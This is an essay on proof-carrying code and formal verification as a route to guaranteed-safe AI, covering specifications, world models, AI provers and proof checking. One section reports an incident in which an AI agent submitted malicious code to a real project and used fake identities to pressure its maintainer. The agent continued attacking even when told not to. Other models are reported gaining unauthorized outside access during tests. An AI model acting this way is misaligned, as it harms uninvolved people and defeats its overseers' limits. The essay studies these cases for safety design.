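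Richer policies returned in 2023 with *Provably safe systems* (Tegmark and Omohundro), which argues that mathematical proof is the only way to guarantee control over artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can match people at most intellectual tasks. The paper builds explicitly on PCC and proposes to take it far beyond type safety.

Under their plan, AI systems first discover useful knowledge and algorithms, then rewrite these as ordinary code with a proof attached, since neural networks are too messy to verify easily. Finally, an industry standard requires powerful hardware to refuse any code without a valid proof. Dangerous equipment, such as a DNA synthesis machine, would likewise not operate without a proof of safety.

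Their argument relies on two facts. No intelligence, however great, can prove a false theorem, so people can rely on a proof they have checked even if it came from an AI they do not trust. And a computer has only finitely many states, so either it can reach a forbidden state or a proof exists that it cannot. If there is no proof, there is a way to break the rule, and a capable adversary may find it. This reasoning works once somebody has described the machine exactly and written a formula for the forbidden states, but it doesn't help anyone write that formula.

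Tegmark and Omohundro want people to keep writing the specifications, with help from AI. They set aside rules such as "don't drive humanity extinct" and suggest starting with easier ones, for example that nobody can get into a computer without valid credentials. Tegmark's talk *Provably Safe AI* describes a success on a toy problem. An automated tool extracted an algorithm from a neural network as Python code, and the researchers used the verification language Dafny to prove that the code adds any numbers correctly. The specification was addition, which mathematicians had defined long ago.

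Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, turned such plans into a general framework with three parts:

- The world model is a mathematical description of how the AI system's outputs affect the world, including what the designers are unsure about.
- The safety specification is a mathematical description of which effects are acceptable.
- The verifier supplies a proof, or a bound on the probability of failure, that the system meets the specification according to the world model.

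In PCC, the processor description served as the world model and the safety policy as the specification, and the producer and consumer shared the verifier's job. The proposal by Dalrymple and colleagues differs mainly in its world model. They want a specification to relate a system's inputs to outcomes, such as whether a chatbot's advice injures the person who follows it. Without a world model, a specification can only relate inputs to outputs.

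Proponents of this approach argue mainly that testing is too weak. ChatGPT's developers tested it for months, but users found ways around its safeguards within a day of its release. Tests are also weak evidence of how a system will behave if it can tell when someone is testing it.

Dalrymple and colleagues rank safety specifications by how much safety each kind would give if it worked. The table applies their levels to an imaginary agent that buys software for a firm.

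| Level | Kind of specification | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | None | The agent buys what it likes |
| 1 | People judge the system by their intuitions | Managers look through some purchases |
| 2 | A rule in ordinary language that a black-box AI interprets | "Buy only what the firm needs", with a second AI model as judge |
| 3 | A hand-written formal rule for a limited property | Spending stays within 500 EUR a month |
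| 4 | A logical formula that contains learned concepts | Every purchase has a usefulness score of at least 7 from a particular AI model |
| 5 | A formula whose parts AI writes and people audit | AI drafts each purchasing rule and an accountant approves it |
| 6 | A hand-written formal rule for comprehensive safety | The firm's whole purchasing policy, including conflicts of interest |
| 7 | A complete formula for everything people might want | None exists |

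PCC's policies were at level 3. The dispute is about how far above that level anyone can go.

### Whether the world fits in a formal model

*On Controllability of AI* (2020) contains an early version of the main objection. It quotes the AI researcher Ben Goertzel, who warns that a safety proof based on current physics could become irrelevant when physicists next revise their theories.

*Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (Dickson, 2024) makes a more practical case, using the Perseverance rover's 2021 landing on Mars. Engineers used formal verification on the landing software, which guaranteed that bugs would not make the software fail, but not that the rover would land. Dickson reports that about half of all Mars missions have failed and attributes roughly 20% of the risk to software. On those figures, perfect software would reduce the failure rate from about 50% to about 40%.

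Biology is harder still. Dickson argues that proving a DNA sequence harmless would require simulating years of its effects on a human body. In 2022, a leading simulation covered 20 minutes in the life of one very simple cell. A human body has about 36 trillion cells, most of them far more complicated.

Dickson also asks how a user would know that the machine in front of them is the one the proof describes, and not one with a hidden defect. PCC largely avoided this problem because the consumer held the code that the proof was about, but someone using a chatbot over the internet does not hold its code. Proof-Carrying Contracts, by Ciliberto and colleagues, offers a partial answer. Before signing a contract, both parties check the program that will enforce it using remote attestation, a hardware-backed method of confirming which software a distant computer is running. This covers the software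 but not the hotel or bank at the other end of a call.

Dalrymple and colleagues anticipated the objection that the world is too complex. They reply first that a world model can include its own uncertainty. Suppose the model is wrong with probability at most `ε` at each step. A system that provably satisfies its specification over `n` steps in the model will then satisfy it in reality with probability at least

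`(1 − ε)^n`

If `ε` is one in a million, a thousand steps are all safe with probability at least 99.9%. If `ε` is one in a thousand, this bound falls to about 37%. The formula is correct, but somebody has to justify the value of `ε`, and past experience is a poor guide when an adversary is looking for situations where the model is wrong.

Their second reply is that an AI dangerous enough to carry out complicated plans must be able to predict the world well, so good world models must be possible. Even if that is true, it may not help a verifier much, because the AI's predictions could come from a neural network that nobody can audit. Dalrymple and colleagues themselves doubt that a model of human behaviour can be both readable and highly accurate.

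They suggest avoiding this problem by having the model list everything a person might do and having the verifier prove the system safe in every case. Proof-Carrying Contracts treats outside services this way. The method is sound as long as the list is complete. But a longer list leaves fewer actions that the verifier can prove safe, and if the list includes every foolish thing a customer might do with advice, the chatbot can give almost none.

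Dalrymple and colleagues add that every approach to safety depends on assumptions about the world, and that a world model at least makes them explicit. This is a good reason to write the assumptions down, but they may still be false.

A reader objected that Dickson was arguing against a stronger claim than the one Dalrymple and colleagues make. Their example is a DNA synthesizer that cannot make certain pathogens, which requires a list of forbidden sequences and a rule for comparing them, not a simulated body. The objection is fair, but a machine proven never to make anything on the list could still make a new virus that nobody has listed.

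The two sides therefore disagree less than the titles of their papers suggest. In a talk called *Formal Verification is Overrated* (2024), Hatfield-Dodds says he likes formal verification and objects to papers that over-claim. Both sides accept proofs about software and about narrow, well-described devices. They disagree about whether such proofs can be combined into a guarantee against the worst things an AI might do.

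### Why harm has no formula

Even with a perfect world model, someone would still have to write the specification. Dalrymple and colleagues illustrate the difficulty with a chatbot that must never give harmful advice. Whether advice does harm depends on who follows it and in what circumstances. The designers could instead forbid advice that the chatbot believes to be harmful, but they would then need a reliable way to read beliefs out of a neural network. In some cases, people also disagree about whether anyone was harmed.

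A designer can write the rule in terms of something measurable, such as the number of complaints, instead of harm. Complaints may track harm well in ordinary use, but a system optimized to reduce them may do so by making it difficult to complain. This is an example of Goodhart's law, that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. The better an AI is at planning, the more accurately the measure has to track harm. Learning the specification from human choices does not remove the problem, because different sets of preferences can explain the same choices, even with unlimited data on them.

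The most useful reply is to specify the behaviour of the whole system when its parts are too hard to specify, as Dalrymple and colleagues recommend. Nobody can write a formula for recognising a pedestrian in a camera image, but engineers can state that a car must not hit one. Ciliberto and colleagues similarly write contracts that state the condition to avoid instead of listing permitted actions, because defining a crash is much easier than listing every situation in which braking or steering could cause one.

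Their scheme is also the most concrete recent test of whether formal rules can apply outside software. Its rules about money, documents and bookings are at level 3, but its rule about hotel ratings is at level 4 because the parties have to trust an AI model's score. The scheme supports the modest version of guaranteed safety, but it doesn't show how to write a formula for harm in general.

### A spending limit

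A limit on spending is about as easy to state as any rule for an agent. Suppose a firm allows its agent to spend 500 EUR a month on software. The obvious condition is

`paid + price ≤ 500`

where `paid` is the total already charged this month and `price` is the next charge.

The agent signs up for a service that costs 45 EUR a month, with a minimum term of one year. The charge today is 45 EUR, so the condition holds. The agent then signs ten more contracts on the same terms. The month's charges come to 495 EUR and every proof is valid, but the firm now owes 5,940 EUR over the year and has 5 EUR a month left for anything else.

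The firm could count the full price of each contract on the day the agent signs it. The rule would then block even one of these subscriptions, because twelve payments of 45 EUR come to 540. The firm probably wanted something in between, such as a monthly limit on charges and a separate limit on future commitments:

`paid + price ≤ 500 ∧ committed + future ≤ 2000`

Here `committed` is what the firm already owes for later months and `future` is what the new contract would add. Each subscription adds eleven later payments, or 495 EUR, so the agent can sign four but not a fifth.

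The firm also has to decide whether a refund restores the budget, which exchange rate applies to a price in dollars, and whether tax counts. Leaving one of these questions unanswered can cost money, but a competent accountant could list most of them in an afternoon. The answers are numbers already in the firm's records, or dates on which to count them. The travel contract of Ciliberto and colleagues settles some of these points in advance by counting commitments, including fees.

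A spending limit also works without a definition of harm. The agent may still waste the money or buy from a fraudster, but it cannot lose more than the limit. Goodhart's law is less of a problem here because the rule limits the money itself rather than a proxy for it. Spending is a favourable case, since many of the things people fear from agents cannot be measured by a number that a rule could cap.

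### The UK AI Security Institute case

In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, gave several models a cybersecurity challenge on a simulated network. AISI's *Incident Report* of August 2026 covers 122 runs with seven models. In 10 runs, an agent took unsanctioned action against real people and organisations on the live internet. Nine of those 10 runs were with Mythos 5, a model from the AI company Anthropic. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports 43 runs with Mythos 5 in total.

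In the most serious run, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real open-source project. It then created fake identities and used them to press the maintainer to accept the code. The maintainer refused, and AISI found no resulting harm.

AISI had deliberately left internet access on, partly so that agents could download tools, and had switched off the developers' filters against hacking. In some runs, a mistake in the prompt also made the task look unsolvable within the intended limits. Nobody had told the agent to stay off the open internet or to avoid deceiving people. AISI says it had not been clear that models with alignment training, which is meant to make them behave as people intend, needed such instructions.

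The rule "never submit malicious code" describes what went wrong in the attack, but malice has no formal definition, and the same code could be an attack in one project and a legitimate test in another. The rule that Tegmark and Omohundro call easy, no access without valid credentials, would not have prevented the attack, because the agent was trying to persuade a person who had valid credentials to let the code in.

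A rule about connections would have worked. Write `dest(q)` for the destination of a network request `q`. The rule is:

`for every request q: dest(q) is in the simulated network, or dest(q) is an approved download site and q only reads`

Submitting code to an outside project, creating an account and sending a message to a stranger all violate this rule. The rule isn't defined in terms of harm, deception or malice. It still leaves a gap, because even a request to read a page can carry information in the address. The approved sites should therefore be copies that the tester controls. The rule would also have made the test less realistic, because human attackers can use the whole internet.

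Like PCC policies, this rule lists what is allowed. The designer of such a rule has to know what a legitimate program needs but does not have to imagine the attacks. In AISI's test, by contrast, the agent could do anything online that nobody had prevented, so someone would have had to think of fake identities in advance to forbid them.

Listing what is allowed was easy for a packet filter, which needs one packet and a little memory. It is harder for a general-purpose agent, which is useful partly because it does things its owner did not foresee. In this case, though, the list would have been short. AISI already used fine-grained network controls in all its other evaluations. It had accepted the risk of open access with earlier models and did not revisit that decision quickly enough as models improved. It now requires a positive justification for internet access. AISI's difficulty was therefore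 in seeing that the test needed a rule, and formal logic would not have shown this. An ordinary network filter can enforce the rule without a proof.

Ciaran Martin, the first head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, gives a different diagnosis. He told Scientific American that this case and other recent ones involved different failures but all lacked monitoring. Monitoring could have stopped the agent sooner, but a monitor also needs some definition of which actions are not allowed.

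### When the agent interprets the rule

AISI could also have written its rule in plain English and left the model to interpret it, as at level 2 of the table. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) provide evidence on how that might have gone in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*. They took a summary of the model's work from just before it submitted the malicious code and added facts indicating that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the test. They then let the model continue with simulated tools, so it could do no damage. Separately, they asked the model whether an attack would harm a real person and whether it was within the limits of the task.

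Mythos 5 needed about four added facts on average before it answered the questions correctly more often than not, but its behaviour did not change. With 16 added facts, it continued the attack in every sample. When the researchers added a section explicitly instructing it not to attack, it still attacked in 3 of 25 samples. They point out that such an instruction would normally be in the prompt, where it might have more effect. Still, a 12% failure rate is far from the guarantee that a certificate is meant to provide.

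If the rule were "do not attack real people" and the acting model evaluated the predicate `real(x)`, a proof that no real person is a target could be formally valid but worthless. In its reasoning, Mythos 5 often concluded that the maintainer was an AI agent because the project contained a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant. Human programmers use such assistants too, so the file was not evidence either way.

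Another group of incidents shows how a false world model could defeat a certificate. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which its models gained unauthorized access to outside systems during tests. The testers had told the models that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected them to the internet. If a certificate had relied on the same description, the agent could have proved any attack safe, because no action in that world model could affect outside systems.

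### Whether AI can write the rule

Writing policies may have been too much work for kernel designers in the 1990s, but AI might now do it. Dalrymple and colleagues hope that AI systems will propose specifications, criticise them, and find cases where two of them give different results.

The last idea is the easiest to make precise. Let `A` be the firm's first spending rule and `B` the version that counts the full price of a contract at signing. A solver searches for a purchase `s` such that

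`A(s) is true and B(s) is false`

The search might return the 45 EUR subscription with a one-year term, which one candidate rule allows and the other forbids. The firm's manager, even one who can't read formal logic, can say whether the agent should be able to buy it, and the answer eliminates one of the rules. But if both rules omit the same thing, the search will not reveal it. For example, two rules about hacking a simulated network could agree on every case inside the network and both fail to cover the rest of the internet.

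Dalrymple and colleagues also describe a way to train AI to translate ordinary language into formal statements. One AI model translates statements from mathematical texts and another tries to prove the results. If a translated statement has a proof and helps to prove other theorems, as the original did, the system treats the translation as correct and learns from it. This is a reasonable test for mathematics, where a bad translation is often false or useless. It would be a poor test for safety policies, because a policy can be easy to prove when it is too weak, such as one that only requires an agent to spend at least 0 EUR.

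There is little direct evidence on how well AI does this job for safety rules. Ciliberto and colleagues write that language models can now translate statements into formal language, and expect this to remove much of the work of writing specifications by hand. They do not measure how often the result matches what a person meant. They treat writing a contract as a substantial task in itself and suggest starting from reviewed templates for common needs such as payments and bookings. Dickson argued in 2024 that there was good evidence that AI helps with proofs, but much less that it helps with models and specifications. AI has since become far better at finding proofs, and a checker can reject bad ones automatically, but only a person can say that a rule is not what they wanted.

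The experiments on Mythos 5 offer some indirect, mixed evidence. The model judged the limits of its task better when the researchers asked it directly than when it was trying to complete the task. That suggests using AI to draft or criticise rules before the work starts, and keeping that job separate from the agent that must obey them. But Järviniemi and colleagues also found that every model they tested gave some invalid reasons when asked whether the maintainer was real. A person would still have to review the draft, and would need to know enough about the agent's surroundings to notice what was missing.

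## Producing the proofs

Necula and Lee saw automating the proofs as a serious obstacle to PCC. Within a few years, compilers could produce the proofs for one property, type safety. Proofs of stronger properties could take experts years, until AI systems began to write them in 2025 and 2026.

### Why the first proofs needed help

The packet filters of 1996 were easy cases, with at most 47 instructions each and no loops. Even so, the inventors' toy prover sometimes got stuck on a step that a person would hardly notice. For example, a programmer had to add an axiom stating that a number greater than 0 is also at least 0.

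Programs with loops were much harder. Necula and Lee tried one, the 39-instruction checksum routine, which has an eight-instruction loop at its core. It ran twice as fast as the C version in the operating system they used, but their prover could not find the loop invariants, so they wrote them by hand.

A small example shows the difficulty. An array has ten elements, `a[0]` to `a[9]`, and a program reads every second one:

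`i = 0; while i ≠ 10 { read a[i]; i = i + 2 }`

The program is safe if `i` is below 10 at every read. An obvious candidate for the loop invariant is `i ≤ 10`. It holds at the start, and together with the loop's own test, `i ≠ 10`, it implies `i < 10`. But the loop does not preserve it, because if `i` were 9, the next value would be 11. In reality `i` is never 9, but the candidate does not exclude that case. An invariant that works is

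`i ≤ 10 ∧ i is even`

A prover searches for a derivation of a formula it has been given. For a loop, somebody must first come up with that formula, called an invariant, and it may need to include a fact, such as evenness, that is not in the safety policy. No method finds a suitable invariant for every program. The producer can avoid the problem by inserting a run-time check before the read, which makes the proof trivial. But the check then runs on every pass through the loop, and PCC's main selling point was speed without such checks.

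### The certifying compiler

A compiler already works out much of what a safety proof needs, and a certifying compiler writes it down. Necula and Lee (1998), in *The Design and Implementation of a Certifying Compiler*, presented Touchstone, which translates a type-safe subset of C into DEC Alpha machine code. One of their examples adds up an array of integers:

`s = 0; for (i = 0; i < length(a); i++) s = s + a[i]; return s`

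The compiler first produces optimized machine code. A safe language normally checks every array index at run time, but the compiler can drop the check here because `i` starts at 0, only goes up, and stays below the array's length inside the loop.

The compiler outputs two kinds of notes along with the code. A type specification states that the program starts with the address and length of an integer array and returns an integer. A loop invariant states that `s` is an integer and `i ≥ 0`.

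Next, a generator reads the machine code and the notes and computes the verification condition. Write `x : int` for "`x` is an integer" and `a` for the address where the array starts. Each element takes up four bytes, so element `i` is at `a + 4i`. For one pass through the loop, the condition is:

`(s : int ∧ i ≥ 0 ∧ i < length) ⇒ (rd(a + 4i) ∧ i + 1 ≥ 0 ∧ s + mem(a + 4i) : int)`

The prover then has three easy things to show: the address is readable because `i` lies inside the array, `i + 1` is not negative because `i` is not, and the sum of two machine integers is a machine integer. A proof checker confirms the result. If the prover fails, the compiler has probably made a mistake. In Necula and Lee's experience, most compiler bugs led to unsafe code in at least one test program, so this procedure also helped them debug the compiler.

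The proof costs the programmer almost nothing, because the source language's type rules already guarantee that `s` is an integer and `a` an array. The compiler also has to establish the range of `i` before it can remove the run-time check. But the same proof would work if the programmer had mistakenly typed a minus sign and subtracted every element. To prove that the program returns the sum, the invariant would also have to include

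`s = a[0] + … + a[i − 1]`

The source program doesn't state this, so the compiler has no way to get it. Certifying compilers can therefore prove with little effort what the source language already guarantees, but they help little with the consumer's own rules, such as rules about locks or payments.

Touchstone produced programs that ran about as fast as those from ordinary C compilers, often within 15%, but its source language had no recursive data structures, function pointers or floating-point numbers. *A Proof-Carrying Code Architecture for Java* (Colby, Lee and Necula, 2000) describes a later system for Java, a language that people used. The system was built around the Special J compiler, which handled objects, exceptions and floating-point arithmetic.

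In 2000 Special J still lacked threads, which let a program do several things at once, and dynamic class loading, which lets it load more code while it runs. Both are everyday features of Java. The compiler also did not yet remove null-pointer and array-bounds checks, so the programs it compiled still ran many of the tests that PCC was supposed to make unnecessary. Colby and colleagues called these features unfinished work and reported no obstacle in principle.

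### Types in place of a separate proof

Typed assembly language, the variant from 1998, has no separate proof. Morrisett, Crary and colleagues, in *TALx86*, describe a practical version for Intel processors. Each label, a named place that the program can jump to, has a list of the types that registers must hold when execution arrives there. In a loop that adds up the first `n` whole numbers, the label of the loop's body reads

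`body: {eax: B4, ebx: B4}`

This means the registers `eax` and `ebx` must each contain a four-byte integer. The checker examines each block of instructions assuming that its label is correct, and confirms that at every jump the registers hold the types the target requires. The labels therefore serve as loop invariants and give the checker enough information to fill in the rest of the proof.

These types have the same limits as the certifying compiler's proofs. The example's last instruction copies the sum into the result register. Morrisett and colleagues point out that the program would still pass the check without it, but would return the wrong number. Their compiler also left array bounds to run-time checks. Xi and Harper (2001), in *A Dependently Typed Assembly Language*, designed types that can refer to values, such as an array's length, so that compilers could remove those checks too.

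By 2008 the technique worked on a large scale. Condit, Chen and colleagues built it into a complex, heavily optimizing compiler (*Type-Preserving Compilation for Large-Scale Optimizing Object-Oriented Compilers*, 2008). The difficulty of producing proofs therefore cannot be the main reason that PCC for type safety failed to spread, but it remains a good explanation for why hardly anyone used PCC for richer policies.

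### What stronger proofs cost

The best-known measure of that effort comes from seL4, a small operating system kernel with a machine-checked proof that its code does what a detailed specification describes. Gernot Heiser, who co-wrote the first paper on that proof, gives the figures in *Benchmarking Crimes Meet Formal Verification*, on his blog microkerneldude. Writing 165,000 lines of proof for 8,500 lines of code took 11 person-years, so one person verified fewer than 800 lines of code a year. The often-quoted figure of 20 person-years includes proof libraries that other projects can reuse.

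Researchers often compare such projects by the number of lines of proof per line of code. Heiser's figures for four verified systems, rounded, are:

| System | Lines of code | Lines of specification | Lines of proof | Proof lines per code line |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| seL4 | 8,500 | 4,900 | 165,000 | 19 |
| CertiKOS | 6,500 | 1,400 | 95,000 | 15 |
| SeKVM | 3,800 | 1,700 | 24,000 | 6.4 |
| Ironclad | 7,000 | 3,500 | 33,000 | 4.8 |

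Heiser calls the ratio in the last column meaningless, because it ignores how much each project proved. By his argument, the column doesn't show that later projects were much more efficient than seL4, though it seems to. He gives the example of a function that sorts a list. If the proof shows only that the output is in order and has the right length, a function that always returns 0, 1, 2 and so on would pass. Requiring every output number to occur in the input excludes that function, but still allows `[1, 0, 1]` to become `[0, 0, 1]`. A complete specification also requires each number to occur equally often in both lists. The proof gets longer with each requirement, even though the code stays the same.

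Heiser also cites 2015 research that found proof size grows with the square of the size of the statement being proved. If that holds generally, a specification twice as long needs about four times as much proof. Splitting a system into ten independent parts would reduce the total proof to about a tenth, but seL4 is hard to split because almost every part of the kernel depends on the others. Much of the work went into invariants about the whole system. The evidence comes from a few projects with mostly manual proofs, so it supports the general trend better than any exact forecast.

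### When the code changes

A proof covers one version of a program. Even a harmless edit can change the formula that must be proved, so that the old proof no longer applies. A certifying compiler solves this by producing a new proof each time it compiles the program. Proofs that people or AI models write are not replaced automatically.

Mandiga and Li (2026), in *How Stable Are LLM-Generated Proofs Under Program Refactoring?*, measured how often such proofs break. They made 458 altered versions of small programs, proved by computer that each behaved exactly like the original, and tried the old correctness proof on the new version. When they moved some or all of a function's body into a helper function, only 4.3% of the human-written proofs still worked, compared with between 13% and 27% of the proofs written by three specialized AI provers.

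One of the programs returns the last digit of a number. The human-written proof replaces the function's name with its definition and then simplifies. After the change, the definition only calls the helper, so the simplifier can do nothing and the proof fails.

Such failures are often easy to repair. Mandiga and Li tried changing a single name in broken proofs, which fixed 51 of 54 human-written proofs and 58 of 85 AI-written ones. But the programs were tiny and their behaviour had not changed. If an edit to a large system makes a shared invariant false, every proof that relies on the invariant needs attention.

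An agent that proves each action separately avoids most of this work, because nobody needs the proof again once the action is over. It may save time by reusing general facts about its tools, but those facts need new proofs whenever a tool's description changes.

### What AI provers can do

One of the strongest results concerns Iris, a framework for proving programs correct that Princeton traces back to Foundational PCC. Its proofs cover programs whose parts run at the same time and share memory, and an expert may need hours or days to prove a single lemma (an intermediate theorem). In *Harnessing Code Agents for Automatic Software Verification*, Kan, Kan and Ertel (2026) deleted the proofs of all 4,257 lemmas in Iris's four core modules and had an AI agent write new ones. The agent was Claude Code, a general coding tool, running Claude Opus 4.7. Whenever the proof assistant Coq rejected an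 attempt, the agent received the error message and tried again, up to 30 times.

The agent proved every lemma, 79% of them on the first attempt. It also proved all 217 lemmas in a verification of parts of Rust's standard library. Earlier AI provers for Coq had proved between 12% and 48% of their targets, which were mostly easier. Volunteers are moving the Iris framework to Lean, and the agent also proved 72 Iris lemmas that nobody had yet proved in Lean, so memory of the published proofs cannot explain the whole result.

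The average proof took 321 seconds of the model's time. The fastest took 8.7 seconds and the slowest 4.7 hours, and the whole run took about 380 hours. That is very little time compared with years of expert work, but experts had already done a large part of the job by writing the definitions and dividing the theory into lemmas of manageable size. Kan and colleagues found that the division matters. In Lean, the same material consists of more and smaller lemmas, and the agent's first-attempt success rate rose from 75.5% to 90.3%.

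The remaining human work has therefore shifted toward writing definitions and theorem statements. Dalal's *An Experiment in Formal Verification with Claude* describes formalizing thirty pages of new cryptography. Such work commonly takes ten times as long as writing the paper, but with Claude it took people one to two times as long, and they spent most of that time on definitions and statements. The formalization also revealed an error in the paper.

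*Scaling Lean Theorem Proving for Real-World Code Verification* (Ganguly, Raghunathan and colleagues, 2026) allows a direct comparison with mathematics. The paper's system, EasyProver, lets an AI model assign parts of a proof to copies of itself, more than 300 of them in the hardest cases. It proved 669 of 672 problems from the Putnam, a university mathematics competition, and all six problems of the 2026 International Mathematical Olympiad. AI has also settled famous open problems in mathematics, some with computer-checked proofs.

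EasyProver did equally well on 600 verification conditions from real software, the kind of formula that PCC's producers had to prove in the 1990s. It proved 588, showed that 9 were false and left 3 open. The systems in an earlier study of the same collection had proved at most 3%.

Ganguly and colleagues then gave the same system a harder test. An AI model wrote short programs in the language Rust, a tool translated them into Lean, and another AI model wrote statements about them. EasyProver had half an hour for each of 2,000 statements and proved 52.7% of them. The rate ranged from 84% for statements about special cases to 31% for explicit contracts about what the program must do. Some of the unproved statements may be false, since an AI model wrote them, but the gap between 98% and 53% is still large enough to matter.

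### Finding invariants and writing provable code

Part of the gap probably comes from loops. A verification condition already contains the loop invariants, because nobody can compute it without them, but in the second test EasyProver had to invent them. The translation also adds details of machine arithmetic that every proof has to handle, and the time limit contributed too.

One of the programs sorts the numbers at even positions of a list upwards and those at odd positions downwards. The statement to prove was modest. It required only that the program never fails and that the output is as long as the input. The 67-line program has six loops, however, and the proof takes up 336 lines. For the first loop, which splits the input into two lists, EasyProver found an invariant about their lengths after `i` steps (the division drops any remainder):

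`length(evens) = (i + 1) / 2 ∧ length(odds) = i / 2`

Later loops read from these lists, and the proof needs the lists' exact lengths to show that the loops never read past the end. So AI can now do for a small program what Necula and Lee had to do by hand for their checksum. But EasyProver failed on a merge sort of almost the same length, although it again had to prove only that the program never fails. The merge sort has eight loops whose positions depend on each other.

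Whole software projects raise this problem on a larger scale. *Vero* (Ye, Lou and colleagues, 2026) gave AI agents 43 projects with 2,705 specifications and asked them to write both the code and the proofs within 90 minutes per project. The best agent, which used GPT-5.5, met 87% of the specifications but completed only 27 projects. In the others, the unproved specifications typically depended on a few shared invariants that the agent never found. Newer models would probably do better, but a success rate per theorem can be misleading, because a consumer that requires the whole policy gains nothing from a proof of only part of it.

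An agent that writes both the code and the proof can choose code that is easy to prove. Ye and colleagues found five cases in which an agent replaced a complicated algorithm with a simpler and slower one. The agents proved all 250 specifications in those cases, but only 201 when they had to use the original code. PCC's producers had little use for this option because they wanted fast code, but a script that an agent writes to run once can usually be slow. Still, the agents seldom used this freedom well. They settled on their code early, and when a proof got stuck they kept working on the proof instead of changing the program.

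The tools may not be able to handle existing software as it is written. *Verifying Linux's Rust Code* (Klaus 2026) reports a proof about Binder, the part of Android through which apps communicate with system services. The proof shows that the code that decodes incoming data never crashes the kernel, whatever bytes an app sends. AI provers helped write the proof, but the translation tool does not support unions, which let a program read the same bytes as different types of data. Klaus's team first had to replace the union with a plain array of 40 bytes and add checks that the two layouts match, so the theorem is about a remodelled version of the code. The leader of the project that brings Rust to Linux also asked whether the translation could keep up as the kernel changes.

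### Whether an agent can prove each action in time

An agent that works under Proof-Carrying Contracts, the scheme of Ciliberto and colleagues, has an advantage over most of these programs. Its sequence of tool calls resembles a loop, and the contract's condition `C` is the loop invariant, since it must hold before and after every call. The parties write `C` once, when they agree on the contract, so they finish the hardest part of a program proof, finding the invariant, before the agent starts.

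An ordinary payment or booking often leaves only simple arithmetic to prove, as with the 900 EUR hotel in the travel contract. The toy prover of 1996 proved formulas of roughly this difficulty in seconds, on a computer far slower than a modern phone. The agent could also prove once that any booking within the remaining budget is safe, and then apply that result to each new price.

The delay grows when the action is a program. An agent may run a script that pays 300 invoices, and a proof about the script needs an invariant about the total paid so far. This invariant is easy to find, but the results for EasyProver suggest that a half-hour search would often fail for scripts in general. The agent could instead make 300 separate payments, each with a simple proof. At 10 seconds each, the proofs would take 50 minutes, which is acceptable for monthly bills but not for a customer waiting at a checkout.

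A slow proof is also harder to complete, because the world changes during the search. If the Airlock runs its background control step once a minute, a proof that takes 321 seconds (the average for Iris) has to allow for six control steps, and one that takes 4.7 hours has to allow for 286. Each extra step can add states that the proof must cover, so an agent that asks for more time may also have to prove a stronger statement.

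Finding the proof is therefore probably no longer a serious barrier for routine actions under a well-written contract. Nobody has yet measured this on real agents, and the average delay may matter less than the slowest cases. For actions that involve nontrivial new code, the barrier is much lower than in 1996 but remains. When the search for a proof fails, the Airlock blocks the action even if it was safe, and the agent has to find another way to do its job.

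## Checking the proofs: size, time and what must still be trusted

A producer may need hours to find a proof, but checking one took milliseconds even in 1996, so slow checking probably did not keep PCC from spreading. The size of the proofs was a problem for some years. Trust was the most persistent problem, because even a short proof checker depends on other components, and a serious mistake in one of them went unnoticed for more than three years.

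### How long a check takes

Necula and Lee timed their checker on a workstation with a 175 MHz processor. IP, ARP and TCP are standard network protocols.

| Packets the filter accepts | Instructions | Size with proof (bytes) | Checking time (ms) | Memory used (KB) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All IP packets | 8 | 385 | 0.78 | 5.5 |
| IP packets from one network | 15 | 516 | 1.07 | 8.7 |
| IP or ARP packets between two networks | 47 | 1,024 | 2.35 | 24.6 |
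| TCP packets to one port | 28 | 814 | 1.71 | 15.1 |

The consumer checks the proof once per program and makes up the time because the code then runs faster. The TCP filter made up its checking time after 1,200 packets compared with an interpreter, 10,500 compared with a version in the safe language Modula-3, and 28,000 compared with machine code with added run-time checks. The network in the experiment carried about 1,000 packets a second, so even the longest of these took under half a minute.

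The checker could fit on five pages because Necula and Lee wrote their proofs in the Edinburgh Logical Framework (LF), a notation in which each formula is a type and a proof of the formula is an expression of that type. Checking a proof therefore means checking the type of an expression, which needs only a few rules. Necula and Lee suggested that programmers who distrusted the checker could easily write their own.

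An AI agent that certifies each action needs a new check every time, so it cannot spread the checking time over thousands of runs. Checking would still be quick. At 2.35 milliseconds each, the checks for 300 invoice payments take 0.7 seconds in total, while finding the proofs at 10 seconds each takes 50 minutes. Proofs in Lean, the language of Proof-Carrying Contracts, may take longer to check than those of 1996, but even if they took a thousand times longer, checking them would be faster than finding them.

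### Why proofs can grow exponentially

The packet filters' proofs were about three times as large as their code. Necula and Lee warned that the ratio could be much higher for programs with many conditionals in a row and no loops between them.

The cause is that each conditional jump splits the verification condition into one requirement per path. If the two paths meet again further on, everything after the meeting point appears in both requirements. A second conditional doubles the number of copies again, so `n` conditionals in a row can produce

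`2^n`

copies of the final requirement. Twenty conditionals give 1,048,576. The copies usually differ, because each path has changed the registers in its own way, and the proof may have to deal with each one separately.

An invariant at the meeting point stops the doubling. The producer states a fact that holds there whichever path the program took, for example that `r1` contains a valid address. The proof shows that this fact holds after either path, and the rest of the proof uses nothing else about the paths. With an invariant after every conditional, 20 conditionals need only 40 short proofs, two for each. Loops require invariants anyway, and Necula and Lee proposed adding them to loop-free code to keep proofs small. Someone still has to find a fact strong enough to support the rest of the proof.

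The notation can also make proofs exponentially large, because an LF proof written out in full repeats the same subexpressions many times (Wu, Appel and Stump, *Foundational Proof Checkers with Small Witnesses*, 2003). Necula designed a compact format that removed most of the repetition and reduced proofs to about four times the size of the program.

Special J, the certifying compiler for Java, did better. In 2000 Colby and colleagues reported proofs 10–40% the size of the code, and expected oracle-based checking, a new method by Necula and Rahul, to bring this down to 5–10%. The consumer runs a simple theorem prover, and the producer sends a string of bits, the oracle, to guide it. Choosing among four possible rules at a step takes two bits, and a step with only one possible rule takes none. A false oracle does no harm, since it leads the prover into a dead end and the consumer rejects the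 code.

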